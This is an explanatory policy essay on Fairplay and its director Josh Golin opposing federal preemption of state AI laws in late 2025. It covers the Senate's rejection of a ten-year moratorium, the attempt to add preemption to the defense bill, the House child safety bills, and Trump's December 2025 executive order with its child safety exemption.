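# Josh Golin and Fairplay against federal preemption of state AI laws, late 2025

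## Josh Golin, Fairplay and the question of who may regulate AI

Josh Golin is the executive director of Fairplay, an American nonprofit that campaigns against the harm marketers and technology companies do to children. In late 2025 Fairplay opposed two attempts to stop US states from regulating artificial intelligence: a provision that Republican leaders in the House of Representatives considered for the annual defense bill, and an executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The Senate had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws that July. The dispute is about whether Congress or the state legislatures should regulate AI, and about what protects children while Congress decides. It continues, and in December 2026 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported competing views from a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry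 representative and a privacy advocate.

Golin joined the organization as an intern in 2003, when it was called the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, and succeeded its founder, Susan Linn, in 2015, according to Fairplay's *Staff* page. In his early years, its main targets were television commercials and junk food marketing. He said in The Hill's *Keeping children safe in a rapidly changing digital landscape* that social media changed that, singling out the launch of YouTube Kids in 2015. The newest target is AI. Fairplay wrote in its *Statement* (2025) of December 12 that AI chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves and their families, that AI toys threaten healthy development, and that nobody yet knows the long-term effects.

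State law matters to Fairplay because the federal government has been so slow to act. In *Written Testimony of Josh Golin*, Golin (2023) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Congress had last passed a law to protect children online 25 years earlier. That law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, stops protecting children at age 13. Fairplay had meanwhile backed California's Age Appropriate Design Code, a state law on the design of online services that children are likely to use. Fairplay also had a state's help in its big federal win. In 2018 Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, that Google was collecting young children's data on YouTube, and in 2019 Google settled for $170 million. Golin told Montoya, in *How to Stop Big Tech Surveil Kids*, that New York's attorney general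 had helped the case by obtaining emails in which Google boasted to advertisers of YouTube's reach among children. He said the FTC had historically brought roughly one case a year under the 1998 act, often against small companies.

The arguments of late 2025 are on record as Fairplay's rather than Golin's own, though he runs the organization and its releases presumably reflect his view. Haley Hinkle, Fairplay's policy counsel, spoke for it against the ten-year ban in May 2025. Fairplay's *Survivor Parents ‘Deeply Disappointed’ in House Version of the Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), released on November 25, quotes members of ParentsSOS, a coalition of bereaved families. Fairplay's release of December 12, 2025 names no speaker. Golin speaks by name in Fairplay's *Statement* (2026) of June 4, on a draft federal AI bill, and in its *Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Approving KOSA* (2026)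 of August 5, on the Kids Online Safety Act. No public statement on preemption in his own name has surfaced from before June 4, 2026.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, which prevails under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Congress can write into a statute that states may not regulate something, which lawyers call express preemption. Even without such a statement, federal law preempts a state law that conflicts with it or that regulates a field Congress meant to have to itself. Frazier and Thierer (2025) note in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that when a statute's wording is disputed, courts start by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional power to protect health and safety, unless that purpose is clear. Lawyers disagree about how far this presumption applies once a statute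 contains an express ban.

How much state law a federal standard overrides depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, and The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) gives the minimum wage as an example. Suppose Congress requires employers to pay at least $10 an hour. If that is a floor, a state can require $15. If it is a ceiling, $10 is the most that any state can require. A moratorium bans states from enforcing their own laws for a fixed number of years, so states could not enforce a minimum wage even if Congress had not set one.

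Fairplay supports federal rules that set minimum protections and let states go further. In August 2026 it signed a letter, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), in support of a Senate bill on chatbots and children's privacy. The signers praised the bill partly because it would leave states free to pass stronger protections for minors. So Fairplay objects to Congress stopping states from doing more, whether or not it sets federal rules of its own. The commentary in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, takes a fairly similar position for different reasons. It argues that the more power Congress takes from the states, the more protection it has to offer in return.

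### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal laws made under it and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him, so it does not have this priority and does not bind state legislatures. Four days after Trump signed the order, EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, wrote, "The president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

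Butler opposes the order, but supporters also saw its limits. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, which favors a national rule, welcomed it in the group's *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*, but he called executive orders "by design, limited" and wanted Congress to finish the job. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* recounts that Trump used the order to tell White House officials to prepare recommendations for a law preempting conflicting state AI laws, which he would not need if he could preempt them alone.

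A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation only if Congress has given it the power to do so. EPIC says the FTC lacks that power over state AI laws.

A president can pressure a state to give up a law that no court has struck down, by having the Justice Department sue and by trying to withhold federal money. According to Broadband Breakfast, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, since Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had supported a moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier.

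### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

Congress has the power to preempt state laws, and in May 2025 the House tried to use it. Republicans put a moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. For ten years, no state, city or county could have enforced a law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered a lot of software, since it included any computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation to materially influence or replace a human decision. The choice of bill was also tactical, because a budget bill of this type needs only 51 votes in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 to overcome a filibuster. But a Senate restriction called the Byrd rule keeps out provisions with no real bearing on the budget. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the moratorium broke this rule, while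 supporters pointed to the $500 million in AI spending that accompanied it.

On May 21, the day before the House passed the bill, Fairplay and three other groups led a coalition of 77 organizations in a letter to congressional leaders. The coalition objected that Congress would wipe out present and future state laws "without putting new federal protections in place", according to excerpts published by Common Sense Media (2025), one of the four lead groups. Hinkle, speaking for Fairplay, likewise called it "outrageous" for Congress both to abdicate its own responsibility for safeguards and to prevent states from acting. She said that families were already facing the risks and could not wait ten years. Her objection to Congress doing both would not apply if it wrote strong rules of its own and then preempted the states.

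The coalition also claimed that the moratorium would block any AI-related legislation, including bills on sexualized AI companions and social media recommendation algorithms. This overstates what the text said. Frazier and Thierer point to an exception for state laws that treat AI the same way as other systems doing a comparable job, so a general ban on deceptive business practices would have survived. But it is hard to identify a comparable non-AI product for a chatbot that poses as a teenager's girlfriend. A state that wanted rules for such chatbots would probably have had to write a law specifically about AI, which is the kind the moratorium was meant to block. The coalition's claim was therefore more accurate for the laws Fairplay cared about most than for AI-related legislation as a whole.

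Opposition was broad and crossed party lines. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI Laws* (2025) describes the resistance from state attorneys general, and 17 Republican governors also opposed the measure. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, its Senate backers tried to save it by renaming it a "temporary pause", cutting it from ten years to five, adding exceptions and tying it to federal broadband money. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. Gundani (2025), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, found the speed of the reversal notable.

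Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort for the moratorium in the Senate, was among the 99 senators who voted to remove it after the compromise failed. The vote is therefore good evidence that this provision could not pass, but weaker evidence that 99 senators objected to preemption in principle. Many people outside the Senate still wanted preemption. In June 2026, *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety*, from the think tank ITIF, still called the removal of the moratorium a mistake.

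### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption first point to the number of bills. Legislators in the United States introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Most bills never become law, so this count overstates the burden, though companies still have to track them. Developers release the same model nationwide and can't easily build a separate version for each state, so in practice the model has to satisfy every state's rules. Frazier and Thierer cite two bills then pending in New York and Illinois, each of which would have required AI developers to file separate reports and undergo regular outside audits. Complying with one such law is a nuisance, but the costs add up as more states pass their own.

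Compliance costs are also harder on small companies, since a startup with ten employees doesn't have the lawyers that a company the size of Google does. If so, a patchwork of state laws could help entrench the big companies, which should bother Fairplay after a decade of fighting them.

Czerniawski also objects on democratic grounds to four states with similar politics setting standards that end up applying in all fifty. New York, California, Colorado and Illinois produced nearly a quarter of the state bills, and people in other states, such as Texas, cannot vote for those states' legislators.

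Preemption's supporters also worry that American companies will lose time and money to state rules while Chinese rivals press ahead. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition of groups described regulatory fragmentation as a threat to national security and asked for temporary preemption while Congress works out a lasting framework. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* called the Senate's vote a serious loss for the country's long-term competitiveness.

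A rebuttal to Frazier and Thierer on the New York State Senate website calls the cost of complying trivial for trillion-dollar companies, and notes that China has caught up with the United States despite having far more national AI regulation. The first point doesn't address the cost to startups. The second is stronger, because it suggests that regulation itself doesn't make a country fall behind in AI. But China's rules are national, and a single set of national rules is more or less what supporters of preemption say they want.

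### The states' reply

The same rebuttal contains a stronger argument, that the choice in 2025 was between state laws and almost no lasting federal AI law, rather than between fifty state laws and a coherent federal one. LawAI similarly argues that the moratorium would have nearly eliminated state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". Tim Storey, head of the National Conference of State Legislatures, said that states had often led on technology "well in advance of federal action" (statement collected by The Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

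"Nothing" is a slight exaggeration, since Trump signed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which made it a crime to share AI-generated revenge porn. Frazier and Thierer also list what a moratorium would have left in place: consumer protection law, civil rights law, liability for defective products, and any state law that applies to all technologies equally. These laws help someone who has already been harmed and can sue a company. They do much less for a parent who wants a chatbot to have safeguards before a child uses it, because general laws rarely tell a company how to design a product.

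Both sides appeal to the same history. Frazier and Thierer point out that Congress restrained the states in the 1990s without putting a new regulatory regime in their place, for instance when it barred discriminatory taxes on internet commerce, and they credit that restraint with the success of the American internet industry. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, believes the social media companies that grew up under this hands-off approach used children as guinea pigs for years. Golin told the Senate much the same in 2023, when he blamed Congress's inaction for emboldening the companies. The persuasiveness of the case for a moratorium depends a good deal on which lesson one draws from the last thirty years, and the 99 to 1 vote did not settle that. By mid-November, according to the Center for American Progress, House Republican leaders were considering using the defense bill to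 try again.

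## The attempt to put preemption in the 2025 defense bill

On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders might use the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to block state AI laws. Congress treats this yearly defense policy bill as certain to pass, so legislators are tempted to add measures that might fail alone. The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025) reprints the Punchbowl News story in which Scalise regretted the loss of the moratorium that summer and said leaders were "still looking at trying to do that." Punchbowl's reporters expected him to struggle because leaders don't like adding anything to the defense bill that loses votes, and he needed support from some of the Republicans who had helped defeat the moratorium.

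The House and Senate had each already passed a defense bill, and neither version addressed state AI laws, according to MacKenzie in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. Leaders would therefore have had to add preemption while the two Armed Services Committees negotiated the final text, and most members would have first seen it in a bill of more than 3,000 pages. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigned against the provision.

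President Trump backed the idea in a post on Truth Social. Toscano and Hayden (2025) recount in *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage* that he told Congress to set a federal AI standard in either the defense bill or a separate one. A federal standard is different from a moratorium, and some supporters of preemption had told Punchbowl that the next attempt should include federal standards or spare more state laws. Nobody outside the negotiations knew whether Scalise's attempt would do either, and leaders never published a text. On December 2, Adams (2025) still described the precise language as unknown in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*.

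### The coalition letter of November 19

Two days after Scalise's remarks, about 250 organizations sent Congress a letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). They addressed it to the Republican and Democratic leaders of each chamber and to the chairman and senior Democrat of each Armed Services Committee. Fairplay signed, along with ParentsSOS, Greenpeace, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and New York City's public schools. The letter lists only organizations, so Golin's name is not on it, and no comment from him on the defense bill has surfaced in news reports, newsletters or hearing records.

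The signers wrote that under preemption, even a company that deliberately designed an algorithm to cause foreseeable harm "would be unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". They cited chatbots that had held highly sexualized conversations with minors and encouraged minors to hurt themselves and others, and people who had used AI to make fake pornographic images of women and girls. They added that attorneys general from all 50 states had warned Congress about AI and child sexual abuse material, and that preemption would wipe out state protections for children's privacy.

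They also objected to the choice of bill, calling the move an attempt at "sneakily incorporating AI preemption in a legislative vehicle" after the Senate had rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. This objection applied whatever the provision's merits, because a rule about chatbots and hiring software has little to do with national defense, and members would have had very little time to read it.

The claim about accountability did depend on the text, but the signers wrote that "this preemption language" would bar attorneys general from enforcing their own states' laws when there was no text to read. The closest comparison is the May moratorium, which exempted laws that treat AI like any comparable product. If Scalise had copied that exception, a parent could still have sued a chatbot company over a defective product. The signers partly conceded this when they also complained that preemption would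 make it hard for states to get the information they needed to enforce general laws on injury and discrimination, a difficulty that would arise only if those laws survived.

Some of their evidence was also irrelevant. For Alabama, they cited the attorney general's appeal to Congress to ban DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, from government devices, which preemption would not have affected. For California and Oregon, they cited official guidance on how existing state law applies to AI, and much of that law is the general kind that the May text would have spared. The examples involving children support the claim that the harms were real more strongly than the claim that companies would have escaped all responsibility for them. Still, leaders had kept the text private, and opponents who waited to read it might have had only days to respond. Opponents had good reason to prepare for a broad version,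 but they should have said they were guessing.

### State officials and bereaved parents

A week after Scalise's remarks, state lawmakers from both parties asked Congress to leave any preemption language out of the defense bill. Their letter had 280 signers at first and soon more than 290, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. BriefGlance's *Parents vs. Preemption* (2025) reports that the first 280 came from 43 states and that 36 state attorneys general also opposed preemption. In a passage quoted by The Washington Stand, the lawmakers argued that states answer directly to their residents and may be able to respond to AI faster than Congress. The states had been using the powers they wanted to keep. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats that also opposed the provision, counted about 100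 AI measures adopted by 38 states that year.

On the evening of December 1, parents whose children had died after online harms protested in Washington, projecting slogans onto the National Gallery of Art, a few blocks from the Capitol. The slogans included "AI Amnesty Harms Kids" and "Stop Sacks' AI Preemption", a reference to David Sacks, the White House's AI chief and a leading supporter of the provision. The organizers were the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, along with ParentsTogether Action, the Young People's Alliance and bereaved families. A Heat Initiative (2025) photo caption names six of the parents: Lori Schott, Maurine Molak, Deb Schmill, Joann Bogard, Christine McComas and Sam Chapman. The caption does not mention Fairplay, but Molak co-founded ParentsSOS, and Fairplay had published that group's statement on the House bills the week before.

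### Why the provision failed

The next day, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. He added that leaders were "still looking at other places, because there's still an interest", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Leaders had dropped preemption from the bill despite what PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) calls intense pressure from the White House. The Senate approved the final bill on December 17. It included many provisions on military uses of AI, which WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes, but it did not preempt state AI laws.

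Republicans were divided. Scalise, Senator Ted Cruz and the White House thought differing state rules would slow American companies and help China. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports that several Republican lawmakers and governors fiercely opposed the provision, as did Democrats. Some of these Republicans cared about states' rights in general, while others were social conservatives who wanted states to be able to act against technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objected that the provision would interfere with child protection laws in Republican states.

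Not all the conservative critics opposed preemption itself. Toscano and Hayden, who work on technology and families at the Institute for Family Studies, wrote that narrow preemption might be appropriate in a separate bill with a federal standard. They wanted Congress to debate it openly and cited a poll by their institute and YouGov in which voters opposed putting preemption in the defense bill by three to one. Other Republicans looked for a compromise that would let states keep protecting children and preventing fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

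It is hard to say who deserves credit for the provision's removal. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* credits a broad coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, but ARI had campaigned alongside them and had an interest in the campaign looking effective. Fairplay was one of about 250 signers of one letter, and there is no evidence that it changed the result on its own. Republican opposition probably mattered most. Most Democrats opposed the provision, so Republican leaders could not lose many of their own members on a bill they had to pass.

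### The House's child safety bills and the feared trade

On December 2, the day Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on 19 bills about children's safety online. The two most important were the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would regulate how social media platforms treat minors, and COPPA 2.0, which would extend the 1998 children's privacy law to teenagers. The Senate had passed versions of both by wide margins in 2024, but neither got through the House. The new House versions were weaker and would override state laws.

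The main provision KOSA lost was its duty of care. The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature" to prevent specified harms to minors. The duty applies where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributed to it. The harms include eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, severe harassment, and some cases of depression and anxiety.

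The House bill would instead require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on four harms: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and other restricted products such as alcohol and gambling, and financial harm from deception. This wording comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6484* (2025). (The privacy professionals' association IAPP gives the bill's number as 6884, which is a misprint.)

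Suppose a video app keeps recommending extreme diet videos to a 14-year-old girl, and she develops an eating disorder. Under the Senate bill, the FTC could ask whether the company should have foreseen this and whether it designed its recommendations with reasonable care. Under the House bill it could not, because eating disorders are not among the four harms. The company would still have to undergo an independent audit every year and, if it knew she was a minor, offer her settings that limit compulsive use. But the House bill left out most of the mental health harms that the bereaved parents had campaigned about.

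The Senate's KOSA overrides state laws only where they conflict with it, and it lets states give minors greater protection. The House version bars states from enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". The House's COPPA 2.0 has almost the same clause (U.S. House of Representatives, *Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act*, 2025). According to LegiPlex's summary, *Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act* (2025), the Senate's COPPA 2.0 leaves states free to go further.

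The phrase "relates to" is broad. The Washington Times (2025) reported, for example, that Texas was suing TikTok under a state law that requires platforms to give parents control over their children's privacy and account settings. The House's KOSA also requires such tools, so the Texas law would very likely have been preempted. ParentsSOS named laws in Maryland, Nebraska and New York that it thought were at risk too. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Frank Pallone (2025), the senior Democrat on the full committee, warned that the bills could also override product liability law and prevent bereaved parents from suing. That is less certain, since judges would have had to decide whether a general liability law "relates to" a statute about platform safeguards.

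Advocates suspected that Republican leaders were offering these bills in exchange for AI preemption. The bills appeared in late November, just as leaders were pushing to put preemption in the defense bill. Toscano and Hayden cited a Politico Pro report that Capitol Hill insiders widely saw the bills as a way to get child safety groups to drop their opposition. In *Tech Oversight Project Slams House Republicans for Pushing Poison-Pill KOSA* (2025), the group's director, Sacha Haworth, accused House Republicans of "dangling a toxic and toothless" KOSA to win a permanent ban on state AI laws.

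The trade would have been a poor one for groups like Fairplay. Both versions of KOSA mainly cover platforms where users share content with each other, so neither seems to apply to stand-alone chatbots. Advocates would have given up state rules on AI companions in return for a weak social media law that would also have overridden state rules on social media. The House package did include a separate chatbot bill, the SAFE Bots Act, so any protections they gained on AI would have depended heavily on that bill.

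The evidence that leaders intended a trade is mostly timing and accounts from anonymous insiders. The House kept working on the children's bills after Scalise dropped preemption from the defense bill, which suggests that they were more than a way to win support for that one deal. But he was still looking for another bill to attach preemption to, and a trade was plausible. By June 2026, when the House was voting on a later package called the KIDS Act, Senator Marsha Blackburn was working with the White House to tie children's online safety to preemption, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

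The House sponsors said they wanted to write laws that would survive in court. Judges had struck down several state child safety laws, often on free speech grounds, and Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who sponsored KOSA, argued that "a law that gets struck down in court does not protect a child". *Congress's Bipartisan Child Online Safety Coalition is Unraveling* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, made the same defense. This is a serious reason to narrow the duty of care, or even to leave it out, but a weak reason to override state laws, because courts can already strike down the unconstitutional ones and Congress would be removing the rest too.

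Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, gave a better argument for preemption when she said that a "child's level of protection should not depend on their zip code". But a federal floor would reduce the differences between states without weakening protection for children in the stricter ones.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *KOSA Markup Letter* (2025) argued for one standard because the internet crosses state lines. The Chamber noted that Congress already keeps states from setting their own rules for airline routes and fares. It also gave an example of two conflicting state laws. Maryland restricts the collection of sensitive data, while Colorado's AI law, due to take effect in 2026, would have barred AI systems with a discriminatory effect. A company that cannot collect data on race, for example, will struggle to check whether its system discriminates by race.

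That is a real problem, but it has little to do with children. On children's safety, the Chamber said only that one state's design rules "could" interfere with another's privacy rules. It also cited a 2022 ITIF estimate that fifty state laws could cost the economy $1 trillion over ten years, but that figure was for privacy laws in general.

The Chamber also wanted state attorneys general to help enforce the federal standard, and the House's KOSA would have let them sue under it. But the attorneys general could not have enforced anything stricter, and much of the work would have fallen to the FTC, which had lost staff under Trump.

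On December 11 the subcommittee sent 18 of the bills to the full committee. KOSA passed 13 to 10 and COPPA 2.0 passed 14 to 10, both along party lines. At the session, Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, accused Republicans of "pretending to take action to keep kids safe online" while considering preemption of state AI laws (transcript in Hendrix, 2025, *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*). Trump signed his executive order against those laws the same day.

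## The December 2025 executive order and its exemption for child safety

While House leaders were still deciding whether to put preemption in the defense bill, the White House prepared to act without Congress. On November 19, the administration circulated a six-page draft order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", as Hendrix reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025). The draft leaked, and the White House then apparently paused it, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). A transcript on the forum LessWrong, *Rumored Trump EO*, has nearly every part of the order Trump later signed, but no exemption for child safety.

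### The letter of December 5

Twenty-two organizations asked Trump in a December 5 letter not to sign the order. Fairplay and ParentsSOS joined Common Sense Media and several conservative groups, including the Center for Arizona Policy, Kansas Family Voice and the Institute for Family Studies. The letter appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It’s Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025).

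The signers accepted that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation. But they argued that blocking those laws before Congress had passed strong ones would leave "a gap in accountability" that would harm children. They asked Trump to lead Congress in writing a federal standard for child safety and AI, in a separate bill and under normal procedure. The standard would in effect be a floor, since states would remain free to legislate on future threats. The signers also reminded Trump that he had himself suggested a separate bill on Truth Social.

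Some of the signers had filed briefs in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. House Republicans were then defending their weaker bills by arguing that courts kept striking down state child safety laws, but the Texas law had recently survived.

Trump signed the order six days later, after adding the exemption for child safety. Sacks wrote before the signing that the White House had "heard the concerns" about child safety and three other topics, so the critics probably had some influence on the text.

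### What Trump ordered

At the signing, Trump said investors would give up if companies "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). This describes the laws poorly. The broad ones in Colorado, California, Utah and Texas include limits on collecting some personal information and requirements that companies be more transparent. Such rules can burden companies, but they are not an approval process.

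Trump's executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days, until January 10, 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, which is to keep the United States dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The task force must persuade a judge that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

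The interstate commerce argument relies on a doctrine courts have drawn from the Constitution. Because Congress regulates trade between the states, a state may not burden that trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. In *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, the Center for American Progress traces the AI version of this argument to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also cites LawAI's view that the argument was unlikely to succeed against the state laws named in the White House's draft.

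The secretary of commerce had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those that the task force should look at. Trump did not define "onerous". The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The secretary could choose the rest after consulting four White House officials, including Sacks. He did not have to consult anyone who works on children's safety, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which also signed the December 5 letter, complained about this in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI*.

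The Commerce Department also had to set new conditions by the same March deadline for the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for rural internet access. States with listed laws would lose, as far as federal law allowed, their remaining "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks.

Other agencies had to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could withhold the money from states that pass conflicting AI laws. Trump set no deadline for this review. A state that already had a conflicting law could get its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period.

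The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, had to start considering a national standard for what AI companies report and disclose. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list, or June 9 if the list came out on the last permitted day.

The FTC had until March 11 to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers when it alters an accurate answer, even if state law requires the change. Trump complained in the order's introduction that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) called this approach a notable reversal because earlier FTC guidance had treated algorithmic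 bias as a liability risk for companies.

Finally, Trump told Sacks and the White House science adviser to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. He set no deadline for this either. Under section 8(b), which contains the child safety exemption, the two officials "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, on data centers (with an exception for general permitting reforms) or on state governments' own use of AI. They could add other topics to this list later.

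### Fairplay's reasons for doubting the exemption

Fairplay responded the next day in *AI Executive Order Still Puts Children at Risk* (2025), doubting that the exemption would hold in practice and asking Trump to rescind the order.

The main reason Fairplay gave was that technology companies had tried earlier in 2025 to sneak preemption into a must-pass bill by arguing that child safety laws were exempt. But the proposal would still have overridden state limits on addictive algorithms and state protections for children's data.

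Fairplay did not name the bill, but its description fits the revised moratorium much better than the defense bill. "Must-pass" suggests the defense bill, but that attempt at preemption never had a public text. Senators Cruz and Blackburn released the text of the revised moratorium on June 29, 2025. A day earlier, Fairplay and three other groups had led more than 140 organizations in opposing the ten-year version, as Encode AI (2025) announced.

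Cruz and Blackburn exempted "generally applicable" laws and gave laws on child online safety and child sexual abuse material as examples. But to be exempt, a law had to deal with AI systems "without undue or disproportionate burden". The full clause is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a release from Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat.

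How much the clause protected depended on whether the burden test applied to every example in the list or only to the last item, judge-made common law. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for LawAI, that it probably applied to all of them. A comma separates the test from the list, which suggests that the test qualifies the whole list. Common law is also general by nature, so it would be odd to worry that it might single out AI. Their example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Nearly all of the act's burden falls on AI companies, so it would probably have failed the test, although Blackburn had negotiated the exemption partly to save it.

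*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the think tank R Street, interpreted the new wording more favorably, as simply confirming that the moratorium would not affect generally applicable laws. That is plausible for a ban on child sexual abuse material that treats AI images like any others, so the consumer group Public Citizen went too far when it called the child protection exemption "meaningless" in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025). But under R Street's interpretation, the wording would do little to protect laws that states wrote because of what algorithms do.

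Blackburn soon abandoned her own compromise, saying it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids", according to Axios (2025). Since she had strong reason to defend the exemption, her reversal is good evidence that it was weak.

Fairplay was therefore right that an exemption naming "child online safety" could still have allowed important laws to be preempted. But it was too certain of the result, because courts would have had to decide what counted as a disproportionate burden. Its claim about children's data is also weaker than its claim about algorithms, because even Cantwell, a firm opponent of the moratorium, thought it was unlikely to override state privacy laws completely and would mainly affect their provisions on AI systems.

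Fairplay also cited the House versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0, which would override state laws, as proof that stopping states from protecting children online was "at the top of Big Tech's wish list". The bills are better evidence of what House Republicans were willing to pass than of what companies wanted most. They still matter because the exemption limits what the White House may recommend, not what Congress may pass. NCOSE made this point too, and counted 11 bills preempting state laws that were advancing in the House that week.

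Fairplay next argued that children also suffer when states can't protect their parents from AI. If a landlord's software wrongly rejects a mother's rental application, her children lose the apartment too. But a state law against biased screening software is not a child safety law, so the exemption would not cover it. This is true, but almost any law that helps adults helps some children. The argument is therefore an objection to preemption in general, which no exemption for child safety could answer.

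Fairplay also argued that safeguards are more urgent because nobody knows the long-term effects of AI on children. A supporter of preemption could reply that the same uncertainty is a reason not to rush into rules that may turn out badly. Uncertainty alone does not show that states, rather than Congress, should write the safeguards. But it does support the December 5 letter's request that states stay free to deal with future threats, since a federal law written in 2026 could not anticipate every product children will use in 2030.

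The order's exemption for child safety laws applies only to the recommendations to Congress. This limit may be the best argument against the exemption, but Fairplay did not raise it. Fairplay treated the whole order as exempting those laws and questioned whether officials would honor the exemption.

### Lawsuits and funding conditions

Nothing in the order's text shields child safety laws from the task force, the Commerce Department's list or the funding conditions, as Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, argued in a post that the National Education Policy Center republished as *Tomorrow's Mess*. Citing his own conversations with governors' offices, Mock accused Sacks of spreading misinformation to Republican governors by suggesting these laws were protected. He thought Sacks could go after New York's law on addictive feeds or Nebraska's Kids Code if he considered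 them onerous.

Mock was right about the text but exaggerated when he wrote that the choice was entirely up to Sacks. The secretary of commerce makes the list and the attorney general brings the lawsuits, though both must consult Sacks. Mock also gave the amount at risk as BEAD's full $42 billion, but the order puts only the non-deployment part at risk.

The Center for American Progress pointed out that Trump specifically addressed censorship, another of the White House's stated concerns, by requiring the Commerce Department to list laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. He could just as easily have told the department to leave child safety laws off the list. NCOSE read the exemption the same way, but was relieved that Trump had not penalized every state AI law, as it had feared he would. It urged supporters to write to the Justice and Commerce Departments before officials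 decided which laws were too burdensome.

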